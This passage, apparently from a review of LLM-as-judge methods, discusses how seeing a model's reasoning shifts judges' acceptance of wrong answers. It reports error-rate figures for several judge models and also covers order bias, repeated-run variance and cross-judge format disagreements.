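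Seeing a model's reasoning alongside its answer can also affect a judge's verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess answers with and without this reasoning. The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of 500 general-knowledge questions correctly. The table shows how seeing its reasoning changed the judges' two kinds of error.

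| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (a reasoning model) | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Seeing the reasoning led the weaker judges to accept more wrong answers, including the judge that reasons by default. The stronger judges used the reasoning to find mistakes, but they also rejected more correct answers. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong, but its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers than before.

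In this study, adding true but irrelevant facts to the reasoning made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and adding false facts had a stronger effect. Both the flow of the reasoning and its accuracy therefore affected the judges' decisions. Tran and colleagues oversimplify when they summarise the study as showing that the mere presence of reasoning sways judges, whatever its factual content.

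The judges in this study had no source passage, so the effect could be smaller when a judge can check the reasoning against one. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the judge only the final answer.

They cite a third study, by Roytburg and colleagues, as evidence that judges favour text in their own style. But that study mainly tested whether judges favour their own answers, and its control removed most of the effect.

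### Order, format and repeated runs

A judge that compares two responses may show position bias, favouring the first or the second because of where it appears. In their tests of self-preference, Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge's two verdicts conflicted. This kind of position bias can't occur when a judge labels one answer at a time.

A judge might give different verdicts if the prompt put the answer before the passage, or listed "ungrounded" before "grounded". *Judge's Verdict* guards against a similar effect by using two prompts that show the generated answer and the reference answer in different orders, then averaging the scores. None of the groundedness experiments described here varied the order of the labels or of the passage and answer, so the size of these effects is unclear. Since every answer would go through the same prompt, an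 order effect would probably make the judge harsher or more lenient with all systems and affect their ranking less.

Testing for an order effect requires a baseline, because a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. When Kochelka and colleagues ran the same prompt twice on 540 sentences, Kimi changed 8.9% of its scores and DeepSeek changed 11.1%. Neither judge's average score moved by more than 0.015 points, because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

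Suppose a new label order changed 54 of Kimi's 540 scores, or 10%, which is hardly more than a repeated run would change. There would be no sign of an order effect if 27 scores went up and 27 went down. If 45 went up and 9 went down, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Judges can also disagree about the format of an answer. DeepSeek and Kimi scored 102,492 sentences with the same prompt, and on 3,337 of them (3.3%) one judge gave the lowest score and the other the highest. About 80% of these were in Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers. Many disagreements were about whether a sentence was in the right language, or whether it could keep the raw names of database relations. A clearer prompt could help here by specifying which formats to accept.
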